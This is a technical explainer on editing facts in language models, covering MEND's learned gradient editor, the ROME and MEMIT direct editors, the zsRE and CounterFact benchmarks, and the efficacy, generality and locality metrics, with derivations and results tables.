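# Model editing with learned gradient editors and direct fact-editing: MEND, ROME and MEMIT

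## What a model edit must do and how it is tested

Model editing means changing a trained neural network so that it gives a new answer on one matter and behaves as before on everything else. Most of the work concerns language models, networks that take in text and assign a probability to each possible continuation. The facts that such a model reproduces come from its training text. When the world changes, or when the text was wrong, the model keeps giving the old answer, and retraining it from scratch is slow and expensive. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues, 2023) traces the first formulation of the problem to a 2020 paper by Sinitsin and colleagues. It also describes a simple workaround, a hand-written rule that overrides the model on a problem input. Such a rule fails when someone words the question differently.

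Two families of methods change the weights themselves, the numbers set during training. A learned editor trains a second network, called a hypernetwork, to produce weight changes for the base model, the trained model before any edit. MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition) is one example. A direct editor, or locate-and-edit method, identifies the layers thought to recall a fact and uses a formula to compute the weight change. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) does this for a single fact, and its successor MEMIT does it for thousands.

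### One outdated answer

A language model trained in 2019 may well answer "Theresa May" when asked who the prime minister of the United Kingdom is. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021), which introduced MEND, opens with this example and shows T5-small, a small question-answering model, making the mistake. Boris Johnson was prime minister in 2021, so the edit consists of one question, "Who is the prime minister of the UK?", and the desired answer, "Boris Johnson".

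A good edit changes the reply to that question and to "Who is the UK PM?", a rewording that the editor never received. It does not change the reply to a question about which team Lionel Messi plays for. MEND's edit of T5-small succeeded on both wordings of the British question.

In another of their examples, the team edited the model to name Andrés Manuel López Obrador as president of Mexico. The edited model did so, but it also named him when asked for the vice president. The base model's answer had also been wrong, so the edit destroyed no correct answer, but it affected a question it should not have. Mitchell and colleagues also point to questions whose answers follow from the edit without restating it, such as whether Boris Johnson is a private citizen. Their tests did not cover these ripple effects, which rewordings alone cannot measure.

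### Layers, weights and gradients

The models in question are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token by a vector called its hidden state, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two things to a token's hidden state: an attention output, which brings in information from other tokens, and the output of a small feed-forward network, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token's vector separately. In the notation of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the paper behind ROME, the hidden state of token $i$ at layer $l$ is

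$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}, \qquad m_i^{(l)} = W_{proj}\,\sigma\big(W_{fc}\,\gamma(a_i^{(l)} + h_i^{(l-1)})\big).$$

Here $a$ is the attention output and $m$ the MLP output. The function $\gamma$ normalises the vector, the matrix $W_{fc}$ maps it to the MLP's inner layer, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry, and $W_{proj}$ maps the result back. MEND, ROME and MEMIT all make their edits in these MLP matrices.

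Each matrix $W$ is a linear layer that takes an input vector $u$ and returns $z = Wu$. The weight $W_{ij}$ determines how strongly input entry $j$ affects output entry $i$.

Changing the weights in a useful direction requires a measure of error, called the loss. For an edit with prompt $x_e$ and desired answer $y_e$, the loss is usually $L = -\log p_\theta(y_e \mid x_e)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the model's weights. If the desired answer is "Boris Johnson" and the model gives it a probability of 1%, the loss is about 4.6; at 97% it is about 0.03. The gradient $\nabla_W L$ has the same shape as the weight matrix $W$, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as the corresponding weight increases. Subtracting a small multiple of the gradient from $W$ therefore lowers the loss. Fine-tuning repeats this step on new examples, starting from a trained model.

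### Why the gradient has rank one

In a model whose vectors have around 10,000 entries, a square weight matrix has about 100 million entries, and so does its gradient. Mitchell and colleagues base MEND on the fact that, for one token, the whole gradient can be computed from two vectors.

Take one token and one linear layer. The output is $z_i = \sum_j W_{ij}u_j$. Let $\delta$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, $\delta_i = \partial L/\partial z_i$, which records how the loss would respond if each output entry moved. By the chain rule,

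$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \sum_k \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k}\,\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial W_{ij}}.$$

The weight $W_{ij}$ enters only the output entry $z_i$, so every term with $k \neq i$ is zero. In the term that remains, $\partial z_i/\partial W_{ij} = u_j$. Hence

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \delta_i u_j, \qquad \text{or, for the whole matrix,} \qquad \nabla_W L = \delta u^\top.$$

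A column vector times a row vector is an outer product. Every row of the result is a multiple of the same row $u^\top$, which is what it means for a non-zero matrix to have rank one. For example, with $u = (1, 2, 0)$ and $\delta = (0.5, -1)$, the gradient has rows $(0.5, 1, 0)$ and $(-1, -2, 0)$. Here five numbers determine six entries, but at a width of 10,000, only 20,000 numbers are needed to determine 100 million entries.

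The same form shows what a gradient step does to other inputs. After a step of size $\alpha$ the layer's output for some input $v$ is

$$(W - \alpha\,\delta u^\top)\,v = Wv - \alpha\,(u^\top v)\,\delta.$$

The output moves along $\delta$, by a distance that depends on the dot product $u^\top v$, which measures how far the two inputs point the same way. In the small example, an input of $(0, 0, 3)$ has a dot product of zero with $u$, so its output does not move, while $(1, 1, 0)$ gets three fifths of the shift that $u$ gets. A reworded question should produce an input close to $u$, so that the change carries over (generality), and an unrelated question should produce one nearly at right angles to $u$, so that its output barely moves (locality). Locality is harder to preserve for prompts whose inputs lie close to $u$ but whose answers should not change.

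An edit prompt has several tokens, and the layer applies the same $W$ at every position, so the contributions add up:

$$\nabla_W L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t u_t^\top.$$

The sum has a rank of at most $T$, the number of tokens. Examples processed together in a batch simply add more terms.

### Efficacy, generality and locality

Write $p_{\theta'}$ for the edited model, $N(x_e)$ for the set of rewordings of the edit prompt, and $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ for a function that is 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. Efficacy is how often the edited model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit:

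$$\text{Efficacy} = \mathbb{E}_{(x_e,y_e)}\;\mathbb{1}\{\arg\max_y p_{\theta'}(y \mid x_e) = y_e\}.$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the edits in the test, and $\arg\max$ picks the answer with the highest probability. Generality applies the same count to the rewordings:

$$\text{Generality} = \mathbb{E}_{(x_e,y_e)}\,\mathbb{E}_{x' \in N(x_e)}\;\mathbb{1}\{\arg\max_y p_{\theta'}(y \mid x') = y_e\}.$$

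Locality, how far answers to other prompts stay as they were, has no single agreed formula. Mitchell and colleagues define it through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a quantity that is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they part:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x_{loc}}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{loc})\,\|\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x_{loc})\big),$$

where $x_{loc}$ is an unrelated prompt and a small value is good. In their results tables they report drawdown instead, the loss of accuracy (or the rise in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) on such prompts after the edit. Mazzia and colleagues define drawdown as a proportion, $1 - \text{accuracy after}/\text{accuracy before}$. The two conventions can look very different for a weak model. A fall from 25% to 24% is a drawdown of 0.01 by subtraction and 0.04 by the survey's formula.

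Tests also differ in whether they require answers to stay *correct* or to stay *the same*. In the Mexican example, the reply about the vice president changed from one wrong name to another. That counts as a failure if the test compares replies with the base model's, but not if it compares them with the dataset's answers. Both versions are still used. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) checks zsRE replies against the dataset's answers, and *KLOD* (2026) checks whether the prediction made before the edit stays the same.

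Efficacy is also called reliability, generality is also called paraphrase, and locality is also called specificity. Mazzia and colleagues add efficiency, the time and memory an edit takes, and say that academic papers tend to ignore it. The same criteria apply when an editor makes many edits in one batch or one after another.

A high score on any one criterion means little by itself. An editor that changes nothing has perfect locality, and a model that outputs "Boris Johnson" for every prompt has perfect efficacy and generality on the edit about the British prime minister.

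### The two main test sets

The older of the two standard test sets is zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), which Levy and colleagues published in 2017 as a question-answering dataset and De Cao and colleagues adapted for editing in 2021. Each record holds a question with an answer to insert, a rewording of the question, and an unrelated question to test locality. The rewordings come from backtranslation, which means machine-translating the question into another language and back. In one record, the question is "Which continent is Mount Andrews on?", the rewording is "In which continent is Mount Andrews located?", and the locality question is about a character in the television series *EastEnders*. The usual split has 244,173 records for training, which only learned editors need, and 27,644 for validation.

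Papers differ in the kind of answer they insert. Mitchell and colleagues use plausible alternatives from the top predictions of another question-answering model, and many of these are false. Meng and colleagues insert the true answer, for example that the Panzer 58 dates from 1958. An unedited model already gives some of these true answers. GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, did so on 22.2% of Meng and colleagues' zsRE prompts, so efficacy scores on this version of the test must be compared with that baseline.

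Meng and colleagues built the second test set, CounterFact, to make the task harder. Each of its 21,919 records replaces a true fact with a false one, so that an editor gets little credit for answers the base model already rated as likely. One record changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. The edit prompt is "The headquarters of Gazi University is in", and one of the two rewordings is "Gazi University is headquartered in". The record also has ten prompts about neighbouring subjects, including the Turkish Historical Society, the Turkish Red Crescent and the broadcaster TRT Haber. To find these neighbours, Meng and colleagues searched Wikidata for other subjects that share the relation and the true answer, in this case other organisations with headquarters in Ankara. The records also include open-ended prompts, from which the edited model writes longer text.

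Neighbouring subjects make a harder locality test than random questions because, as Meng and colleagues argue, they lie close to the edited subject in the model's internal space. In the formula for a gradient step, their inputs $v$ have a large dot product with $u$. The input for a question about *EastEnders* probably does not, so an edit can damage many facts about subjects close to Gazi University without changing the answer to that question. Meng and colleagues' results for fine-tuned GPT-2 XL support this. On zsRE, accuracy on the unrelated questions fell from 24.2% before editing to 23.2% after. On CounterFact, the share of neighbouring prompts that passed fell from 78.1% to 40.4%. The two tests score answers by different rules, so the choice of prompts may not account for the whole gap, but a one-point drop on zsRE is weak evidence that an edit has stayed local.

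Researchers still use both datasets, as in *KLOD* and *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026). In a CounterFact example from the second paper, the edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux to English, and a test then checks that the model still gives French as the mother tongue of the politician Léon Blum.

### Three scores called "ES"

CounterFact has its own scoring rule. Let $o^*$ be the new, false object (Glasgow) and $o^c$ the true one (Ankara). An edit succeeds if $p_{\theta'}(o^* \mid x_e) > p_{\theta'}(o^c \mid x_e)$. The Paraphrase Score (PS) applies the same comparison to the rewordings. The Neighbourhood Score (NS) reverses the comparison on the prompts about neighbours, where the true object should remain more probable. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), the MEMIT paper, uses the same comparisons.

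An edit can pass this test even if the new answer is not the model's top answer. If the edited model gives Istanbul a probability of 30%, Glasgow 2% and Ankara 1%, the edit counts as a success because Glasgow is ahead of Ankara.

The ROME and MEMIT papers use the abbreviation ES for this comparison, but other papers use it differently. *Massive Editing for Large Language Model via Meta Learning* (Tan, Zhang and Fu, 2023), which introduced MALMEN, a learned editor for large batches, uses ES in yet another sense.

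| Where | Prompts that ES covers | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| MEND, in Mitchell and colleagues | The edit prompt and its rewordings, averaged | The new answer is the top answer |
| ROME and MEMIT, on CounterFact | The edit prompt | The new object is more probable than the old one |
| MALMEN, in Tan and colleagues | The edit prompt | The new answer is the top answer |

If each edit has one rewording, an editor that succeeds on every edit prompt and half of the rewordings scores 75% by MEND's definition and 100% by MALMEN's. The ROME and MEMIT papers use different rules for different test sets. On zsRE, they too require the new answer to be the top answer. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* does the same, so a reader in 2026 still has to check which test set an efficacy figure comes from before comparing it with another.

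### Fine-tuning on a single example

The obvious way to change a model's answer about the UK prime minister from Theresa May to Boris Johnson is to fine-tune the model on that one question until it answers correctly. Fine-tuning needs no second network or theory of where facts are stored, and it works if the edit is tested only on that question.

Meng and colleagues tested it on the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J with 2,000 CounterFact records. For each edit they changed only $W_{proj}$ in one layer, which they had chosen in advance by finding where the neighbourhood score peaked. They used the Adam optimiser and stopped when the loss reached 0.03, which corresponds to a probability of about 97% for the new answer. They also ran a constrained version in which no weight could change by more than a fixed amount (0.00005 for GPT-J). The overall score is the harmonic mean of ES, PS and NS,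 an average that one low value pulls down strongly.

| GPT-J on CounterFact | ES | PS | NS | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% | 23.6 |
| Fine-tuned | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% | 25.5 |
| Fine-tuned, constrained | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% | 68.7 |

Plain fine-tuning succeeded on every edit and nearly every rewording, but it also made the new answer more probable than the true one for almost 90% of the neighbouring prompts. At that rate, an edit moving Gazi University to Glasgow would also make the model favour Glasgow over Ankara for most of Ankara's other institutions. Fine-tuning's overall score was barely above the unedited model's. The fine-tuned model's writing also got worse. After an edit making the musician Garth Knox a native of Frankfurt, GPT-J completed a sentence about his parents by repeating "Frankfurt" over and over.

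These results are unsurprising because the loss contains only the edit prompt. It does not penalise changes to the model's answers about the Turkish Red Crescent, and the quickest way to raise the probability of "Glasgow" to 97% may well be to raise it for anything that resembles the prompt. Limiting the size of the weight change protects the neighbours, but the edit then holds for fewer than half of the rewordings.

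Mitchell and colleagues had found much the same trade-off a year earlier on a different task, in which GPT-J had to continue passages of text in a prescribed way. Fine-tuning scored 0.80 on their version of ES. Adding a penalty for changing the model's predictions on unrelated text reduced the damage only slightly and lowered ES to 0.36. On zsRE, however, fine-tuning did almost as well as MEND. With T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, it reached an ES of 0.87 against MEND's 0.89, and the drawdown on unrelated questions was below 0.001 for both. Mitchell and colleagues suspected that the T5 models were not fully trained for question answering, so any edit also gave them a little more training on the task. The unrelated questions were also chosen at random, and testing GPT-2 XL on random questions had barely revealed the damage to it.

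The 10.3% figure comes from one 2022 fine-tuning recipe, which updated a single layer on a single example with a loss that covered only that example. Researchers have since built stronger fine-tuning baselines, and a new editor has to beat those as well.

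## How MEND trains a network to rewrite gradients

Fine-tuning on a single example does damage because its loss covers only that example. To address this, developers of learned editors train the editor in advance on thousands of practice edits. They check how the edited model answers rewordings and unrelated prompts, and adjust the editor so that later edits do better on both. This is a form of meta-learning, in which an inner step makes an edit and an outer step improves how edits are made. Two methods had applied meta-learning to model editing before MEND.

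### Retraining the base model so that it edits well

Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Editable Neural Networks*, kept ordinary gradient descent as the editor and retrained the base model to suit it. Their edit takes up to $k$ gradient steps on the loss

$$l_e(\theta) = \max_y \log p_\theta(y \mid x_e) - \log p_\theta(y_e \mid x_e),$$

which is zero when the desired answer $y_e$ is the model's top answer and positive otherwise, so the editor knows when to stop. With $\hat\theta$ for the weights after those steps, the training objective is

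$$L_{base}(\theta) + c_{edit}\,\max\big(0,\, l_e(\hat\theta)\big) + c_{loc}\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\hat\theta}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

$L_{base}$ is the loss on the model's original task. The term with $c_{edit}$ penalises edits that have not succeeded within $k$ steps, and the KL term penalises edits that change other predictions.

The edited weights $\hat\theta$ depend on $\theta$, so training has to differentiate through the edit. After one gradient step, $\hat\theta = \theta - \alpha\nabla l_e(\theta)$, and the derivative of $\hat\theta$ with respect to $\theta$ contains the second derivatives of $l_e$. Computing with these takes a lot of memory.

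Editable training worked well on a small image classifier. Sinitsin and colleagues made 1,000 separate edits to a ResNet-18 network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Each edit assigned a random label to one test image. Edits changed the error rate by an average of 1.77 percentage points in the ordinary network and 0.86 points in the network given editable training. Before any edits, the two networks had almost the same error rate (6.3% and 6.31%). Giving locality more weight in training reduced the average change to 0.65 points but raised the error rate before editing to 7.19%. Editable training took about two and a half times as long as ordinary training.

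The results were similar on German-to-English translation. Editing the ordinary model lowered its BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, by 0.76 points. Editable training reduced the drop to 0.35 points, or 0.17 with a smaller step size, and did not make the model's translations worse before editing.

The drawback is that the base model changes before anyone requests an edit. Mitchell and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees that the retrained model will give the same answers as the original. Training also has to keep a copy of the original in memory to hold the new version close to it. For a model with billions of parameters, that copy alone takes up a lot of memory.

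### Predicting a mask over the gradient

KnowledgeEditor, from De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, leaves the base model alone until an edit arrives. A separate hypernetwork reads the text of the edit (the question, the model's present answer and the desired answer) with an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes text token by token. From the resulting summary it predicts four vectors $a, b, c, d$ and a number $\eta$ for each weight matrix $W$. The weight change is

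$$\Delta W = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\eta)\,\big(A \odot \nabla_W L + B\big), \qquad A = \mathrm{softmax}(a)\,c^\top, \quad B = \mathrm{softmax}(b)\,d^\top,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry, the softmax function turns a vector into positive numbers that sum to one, and the sigmoid squeezes $\eta$ into the range from 0 to 1. The matrix $A$ acts as a mask over the gradient and $B$ as an offset. Both have rank one, so the hypernetwork has to predict only a few vectors per matrix.

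A rank-one mask can do only a limited amount. Write $p$ for $\mathrm{softmax}(a)$ and recall that the gradient is a sum over tokens, $\sum_t \delta_t u_t^\top$. Then

$$(p\,c^\top) \odot \sum_t \delta_t u_t^\top = \sum_t (p \odot \delta_t)(c \odot u_t)^\top.$$

The mask multiplies every $\delta_t$ elementwise by the same vector $p$ and every $u_t$ by the same vector $c$, so it cannot keep one token's contribution and suppress another's unless their large entries are in different positions.

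De Cao and colleagues trained the hypernetwork to succeed on the edit while keeping the KL divergence on other inputs below a margin. They tightened the margin by multiplying it by 0.8 whenever more than 90% of the practice edits succeeded. When they limited the size of the weight change instead, the edited models kept fewer than half of their other predictions, compared with about 98% under the KL constraint, so a small distance between two models' weights is evidently a poor guide to whether they behave alike.

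With BART-base, a question-answering model of 139 million parameters, KnowledgeEditor succeeded on 94.7% of zsRE edits and left 98.7% of the other predictions unchanged. Fine-tuning all the layers succeeded on every edit but left only 67.6% unchanged. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset of true and false claims, KnowledgeEditor's edits also applied to 82.7% of rewordings, and to 95.3% after De Cao and colleagues added rewordings to the training objective. MEND's training loss also uses rewordings.

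When Mitchell and colleagues ran KnowledgeEditor on larger models, with 2.7 to 11 billion parameters, it succeeded on only 0% to 4% of the test prompts. They suspected that weight changes are hard to predict from text, since the network that predicts the mask does not receive the gradient it will mask. They also suspected that rank-one masks and offsets are too restrictive for longer answers, but they did not test the two explanations separately.

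### Giving the gradient to the editor

MEND keeps the base model fixed, as KnowledgeEditor does, but its editor takes the gradient as input. At each token $t$ of the edit example, a linear layer has an input $u_t$ and an output gradient $\delta_t$. The editor network maps this pair to a new pair, the pseudoactivation $\tilde u_t$ and the pseudodelta $\tilde\delta_t$. Their outer products, summed over the tokens, replace the gradient:

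$$\tilde\nabla_W = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \tilde\delta_t\,\tilde u_t^\top, \qquad \tilde W = W - \alpha\,\tilde\nabla_W.$$

Here $\tilde W$ is the edited matrix and $\alpha$ is a scalar step size that MEND learns for each layer. Each token contributes a rank-one term, so the rank of the whole edit can reach 10 or even 100, depending on the length of the text.

After such an edit, the layer's output for any input $v$ is

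$$\tilde W v = W v - \alpha \sum_t (\tilde u_t^\top v)\,\tilde\delta_t.$$

The pseudoactivations therefore determine which inputs the edit affects, and the pseudodeltas determine which way the outputs move. In the earlier example with $u = (1, 2, 0)$, a plain gradient step moved the output for $v = (1, 1, 0)$ three fifths as far as the output for $u$, because their dot products with $u$ were 3 and 5. Suppose the editor replaces $u$ with $\tilde u = (-5, 5, 0)$. The dot product of $\tilde u$ with $u$ is still 5, so the edited prompt gets the same shift as before, but its dot product with $v$ is 0, so the output for $v$ does not change.

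In a real edit, the editor receives only $u$ and $\delta$, not $v$, so it has to rely on regularities it learned in training. For instance, if many unrelated questions produce inputs with a large component in one direction, the editor can learn to remove that direction from $\tilde u$.

Working on the two vectors also makes the editor small enough to train. Take a square weight matrix of width $d = 10{,}000$. A linear editor that took in the full gradient would have $d^2$ inputs, and even if it returned only the two vectors of a rank-one edit, it would have $2d$ outputs. With one parameter for each pair of input and output, it would need

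$$d^2 \times 2d = 2d^3 = 2 \times 10^{12}$$

parameters. That is two trillion for editing a single matrix, about 180 times the size of the largest model that Mitchell and colleagues edited. Passing the gradient through a bottleneck of $r$ numbers would bring the count down to $r(d^2 + 2d)$, but this still comes to about 100 million for each unit of $r$.

An editor that receives $u$ and $\delta$ has $2d = 20{,}000$ inputs and as many outputs. A full linear map from inputs to outputs would have $4d^2$, or 400 million, parameters. MEND reduces the number of parameters further by building each of the editor's matrices as a product $UV$ of two thin matrices. With a bottleneck of 1,000, the two thin matrices have 40 million parameters in total.

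### Choosing layers and collecting practice edits

Training starts with choosing which weight matrices to make editable. Mitchell and colleagues chose the MLP matrices near the output end of the model. In GPT and BERT models, they used the six MLP matrices in the last three transformer blocks. T5 and BART have one stack of layers that reads the input (the encoder) and another that writes the answer (the decoder). For these models, they used the eight MLP matrices in the last two blocks of each stack.

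The MEND researchers chose to edit MLP weights based on experiments. When they edited the attention matrices of the same blocks instead, their success score fell from 0.88 to 0.54 on GPT-J and from 0.89 to 0.78 on T5-XXL. One reason they offer is that the MLPs hold most of a transformer's parameters. KnowledgeEditor, which could change any part of BART, made its largest changes to the attention matrices, so the best place to edit seems to depend on both the editor and the model.

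Each practice edit needs a prompt and its new answer, a rewording of the prompt, and an unrelated input. One FEVER record labels the claim "Nepal borders France" as true, rewords it as "Nepal is bordered by France", and uses a claim about the three regions of Belgium as the unrelated input. The new answers need not be true, but the practice edits should resemble the edits that users will want. A zsRE-style example changes the birthplace of the novelist Ursula K. Le Guin from Berkeley to Addis Ababa, and changing a person's birthplace is a common kind of edit.

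For GPT-style models, Mitchell and colleagues built a third dataset of about 68,000 passages from Wikipedia articles. Each edit makes the model continue a passage with ten tokens sampled from distilGPT-2, a small language model. In place of a rewording, they test generality with the same passage after cutting up to half of its tokens from the beginning. This is a mild test, because the words just before the continuation stay the same.

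### From the cached vectors to a weight change

To make an edit, MEND runs the base model once on the prompt and stores the input $u$ to each editable layer at every token. It then computes the loss $-\log p_\theta(y_e \mid x_e)$ and backpropagates it to get $\delta$ for the same layers and tokens. These steps are the same as in the first step of fine-tuning.

The two vectors, joined end to end, form the editor's input $z = (u, \delta)$. For layer $\ell$ the editor computes

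$$h_\ell = z_\ell + \sigma\big(s_\ell^1 \odot (U_1V_1 z_\ell + b) + o_\ell^1\big),$$

$$g(z_\ell) = h_\ell + \sigma\big(s_\ell^2 \odot U_2V_2 h_\ell + o_\ell^2\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative entries with zero. The output has the same length as the input. MEND splits it back into $\tilde u$ and $\tilde\delta$, forms the outer product, adds up the products over the tokens, and subtracts the sum from $W$ with the learned step size. The edit takes a single step, whereas the fine-tuning baselines could take up to 100.

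The matrices $U$ and $V$ have no layer index because layers share them. The length of $z$ depends only on the shape of the weight matrix, so one editor can serve every matrix of that shape. A transformer's MLPs contain matrices of two shapes, one leading into the inner layer and one leading out, so MEND trains two sets of editor parameters however many blocks it edits. Each layer has its own scale vector $s_\ell$ and offset $o_\ell$, which let the shared editor treat layers somewhat differently. *HiEdit* (2026), a learned editor for long series of edits, uses the same factored gradients, shares editor parameters between matrices of the same shape, and also gives each layer its own scales and offsets.

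### Training only the editor

After a practice edit, the outer step measures two losses on the edited model, whose weights are $\tilde\theta$:

$$L_e = -\log p_{\tilde\theta}(y'_e \mid x'_e), \qquad L_{loc} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{loc})\,\|\,p_{\tilde\theta}(\cdot \mid x_{loc})\big).$$

MEND computes the edit loss $L_e$ on the rewording $x'_e$ and its answer $y'_e$ rather than on the prompt that produced the gradient. An editor that fixed only the exact wording of each prompt would therefore have a high loss. This is how MEND can train the editor to make edits that generalize to rewordings, which fine-tuning on one prompt does not directly train for.

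The total loss is

$$L_{MEND} = c_e L_e + L_{loc}, \qquad c_e = 0.1.$$

Mitchell and colleagues weighted $L_e$ by 0.1 for every model and dataset. If the edited model gives the new answer a probability of only 1% on the rewording, $L_e$ is about 4.6 and adds 0.46 to the total loss. A KL divergence of 0.46 on the unrelated input adds the same amount.

For question answering, computing the exact KL divergence would require summing over all possible answers. Mitchell and colleagues approximate it by comparing the two models' next-token predictions along the known answer to the unrelated question. For passages of text, they compare the predictions at every token.

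The Adam optimiser then adjusts the editor's parameters and nothing else, and the next practice edit starts again from the original base model. Because the base weights never change during training, $u$ and $\delta$ are fixed inputs to the editor. Let $G$ be the gradient of $L_{MEND}$ with respect to the edited matrix $\tilde W$. For a single token, where $\tilde W = W - \alpha\,\tilde\delta\tilde u^\top$, the loss has the gradients

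$$\frac{\partial L_{MEND}}{\partial \tilde\delta} = -\alpha\, G\,\tilde u, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{MEND}}{\partial \tilde u} = -\alpha\, G^\top \tilde\delta.$$

Backpropagation carries the gradients of the training loss through the edited weights into the editor's parameters. This requires no second derivatives of the base model, which accounts for much of the memory that MEND saves over Editable Neural Networks. Mitchell and colleagues report that training takes less than a day on a single GPU, even for models with more than 10 billion parameters. After training, an edit needs only the prompt and the new answer, not the reworded prompt or unrelated input used during training.

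Researchers still train MEND in much this way when they need a baseline, but the settings vary, so two papers that report results for MEND may have trained rather different editors. For example, *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026) applies MEND to models that take in both images and text. It sets the trade-off between the two losses at 1.0, measures locality on three unrelated inputs per edit, and adds a small penalty on the size of the weight change.

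### Starting from the fine-tuning step

Mitchell and colleagues initialise the editor so that it returns its input unchanged, which they call identity initialisation. They set $U_1$ and $U_2$ to zero and only $V_1$ and $V_2$ to random values, so the products $U_1V_1$ and $U_2V_2$ are zero and the ReLU terms vanish. The editor therefore starts from something close to an ordinary fine-tuning step and learns to improve on it. If all its initial weights were random, it would turn a useful gradient into noise and have to relearn what the gradient already contained.

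The entries of $u$ and $\delta$ can differ by several orders of magnitude, and a network that receives both in one vector trains slowly and poorly. MEND therefore normalises each entry to have mean zero and variance one over the edit training set.

Mitchell and colleagues removed these features one at a time in experiments with two small models, distilGPT-2 (82 million parameters) on the passage-continuation task and BART-base on zsRE. Their edit success score (ES) is the average over the edit prompt and its rewordings.

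| Version of MEND | distilGPT-2, ES | distilGPT-2, rise in perplexity | BART-base, ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 0.86 | 0.225 | above 0.99 |
| No sharing between layers | 0.86 | 0.195 | above 0.99 |
| No input normalisation | 0.02 | 0.370 | 0.97 |
| No identity initialisation | 0.27 | 0.898 | 0.94 |
| Rewrites only $u$ | 0.63 | 0.559 | 0.98 |
| Rewrites only $\delta$ | 0.80 | 0.445 | 0.99 |
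| Rewrites only the shorter of the two | 0.80 | 0.593 | 0.98 |

On distilGPT-2, MEND barely works without normalisation and works poorly without identity initialisation. Removing either also makes training take about ten times as long. Sharing parameters barely reduces performance. On zsRE, every version scores at least 0.94, so testing only on zsRE could have made normalisation seem optional.

The version that rewrites only the shorter vector needs the smallest editor. Mitchell and colleagues took its score of 0.80 as a sign that MEND could scale to models of more than 100 billion parameters. But this version raised perplexity more than two and a half times as much as the full version did, and they tested it on models about a thousand times smaller than those.

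### Results on single edits

In their main experiment, from 2021, Mitchell and colleagues tested editing methods on four of the largest models then publicly available. Every method edited the same matrices, one edit at a time. Fine-tuning ran until the new answer ranked first, or for at most 100 steps. The version of fine-tuning with a KL penalty had access to the training data during each edit, an advantage MEND lacks. GPT-Neo and GPT-J continued passages, and the T5 models answered zsRE questions.

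| Method | GPT-Neo (2.7B), ES | GPT-J (6B), ES | GPT-J, rise in perplexity | T5-XL (2.8B), ES | T5-XXL (11B), ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.125 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning with KL penalty | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.109 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| KnowledgeEditor | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.068 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| MEND | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.031 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

Of the two largest models, GPT-J gives the more informative comparison. On it, MEND succeeded more often than fine-tuning and did about a quarter of the damage to the model's predictions on other text. On T5-XXL the two methods were almost level, and because Mitchell and colleagues used one random seed throughout, we can't tell whether the 0.02 gap would appear again in a second run. MEND's lead on T5-XL, 0.88 to 0.58, is far too wide to raise that doubt, but the paper does not explain why fine-tuning did so much worse on the smaller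 T5.

Editable Neural Networks is missing from the table because it did not fit in memory. On smaller models, it was at least as good as MEND on two of the three tasks. It scored 0.93 on distilGPT-2 with a perplexity rise of 0.094, against MEND's 0.86 and 0.225, and 0.99 on BART-base against MEND's 0.98. MEND was slightly ahead only on FEVER with BERT-base. MEND's advantages were that it could run on large models and left the base model unchanged until an edit arrived. The memory limit was partly due to the experimental setup, since Mitchell and colleagues used a single GPU and their own implementation of Editable Neural Networks, without gradient checkpointing, a standard technique that saves memory by recomputing some values.

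Mitchell and colleagues also tested an editor that changes no weights. It stores the average hidden state of the edit prompt and returns the stored answer when a new prompt's hidden state is close enough. With a threshold that did about as much damage as MEND, this cache scored above 0.99 on zsRE, slightly better than MEND's 0.98. Success on the ordinary zsRE test is therefore weak evidence that an editor has changed what the model can do with a fact.

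The cache did much worse on other tests, scoring 0.32 against MEND's 0.66 on a harder version of zsRE and 0.001 against 0.86 on the passage task. It was also sensitive to its threshold. Halving the threshold lowered its zsRE score to 0.70, and doubling it lowered the model's accuracy on unrelated questions by 22 points.

### Many edits in one batch

To make several edits at once, MEND computes a weight change for each edit from the same unedited model and adds the changes together. Mitchell and colleagues tested this on BART-base with zsRE, training a separate editor for each batch size. In Mitchell's released code, a run with five edits uses batches of six examples, five for making the edits and one for measuring the damage.

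| Edits at once | MEND, ES | MEND, fall in accuracy | Editable Neural Networks, ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.002 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.005 | 0.94 |
| 25 | 0.89 | 0.011 | 0.35 |
| 75 | 0.78 | 0.011 | 0.16 |
| 125 | 0.67 | 0.012 | 0.11 |

The text of the paper gives 96% for 25 edits. The table's 0.89 fits better with the scores on either side of it.

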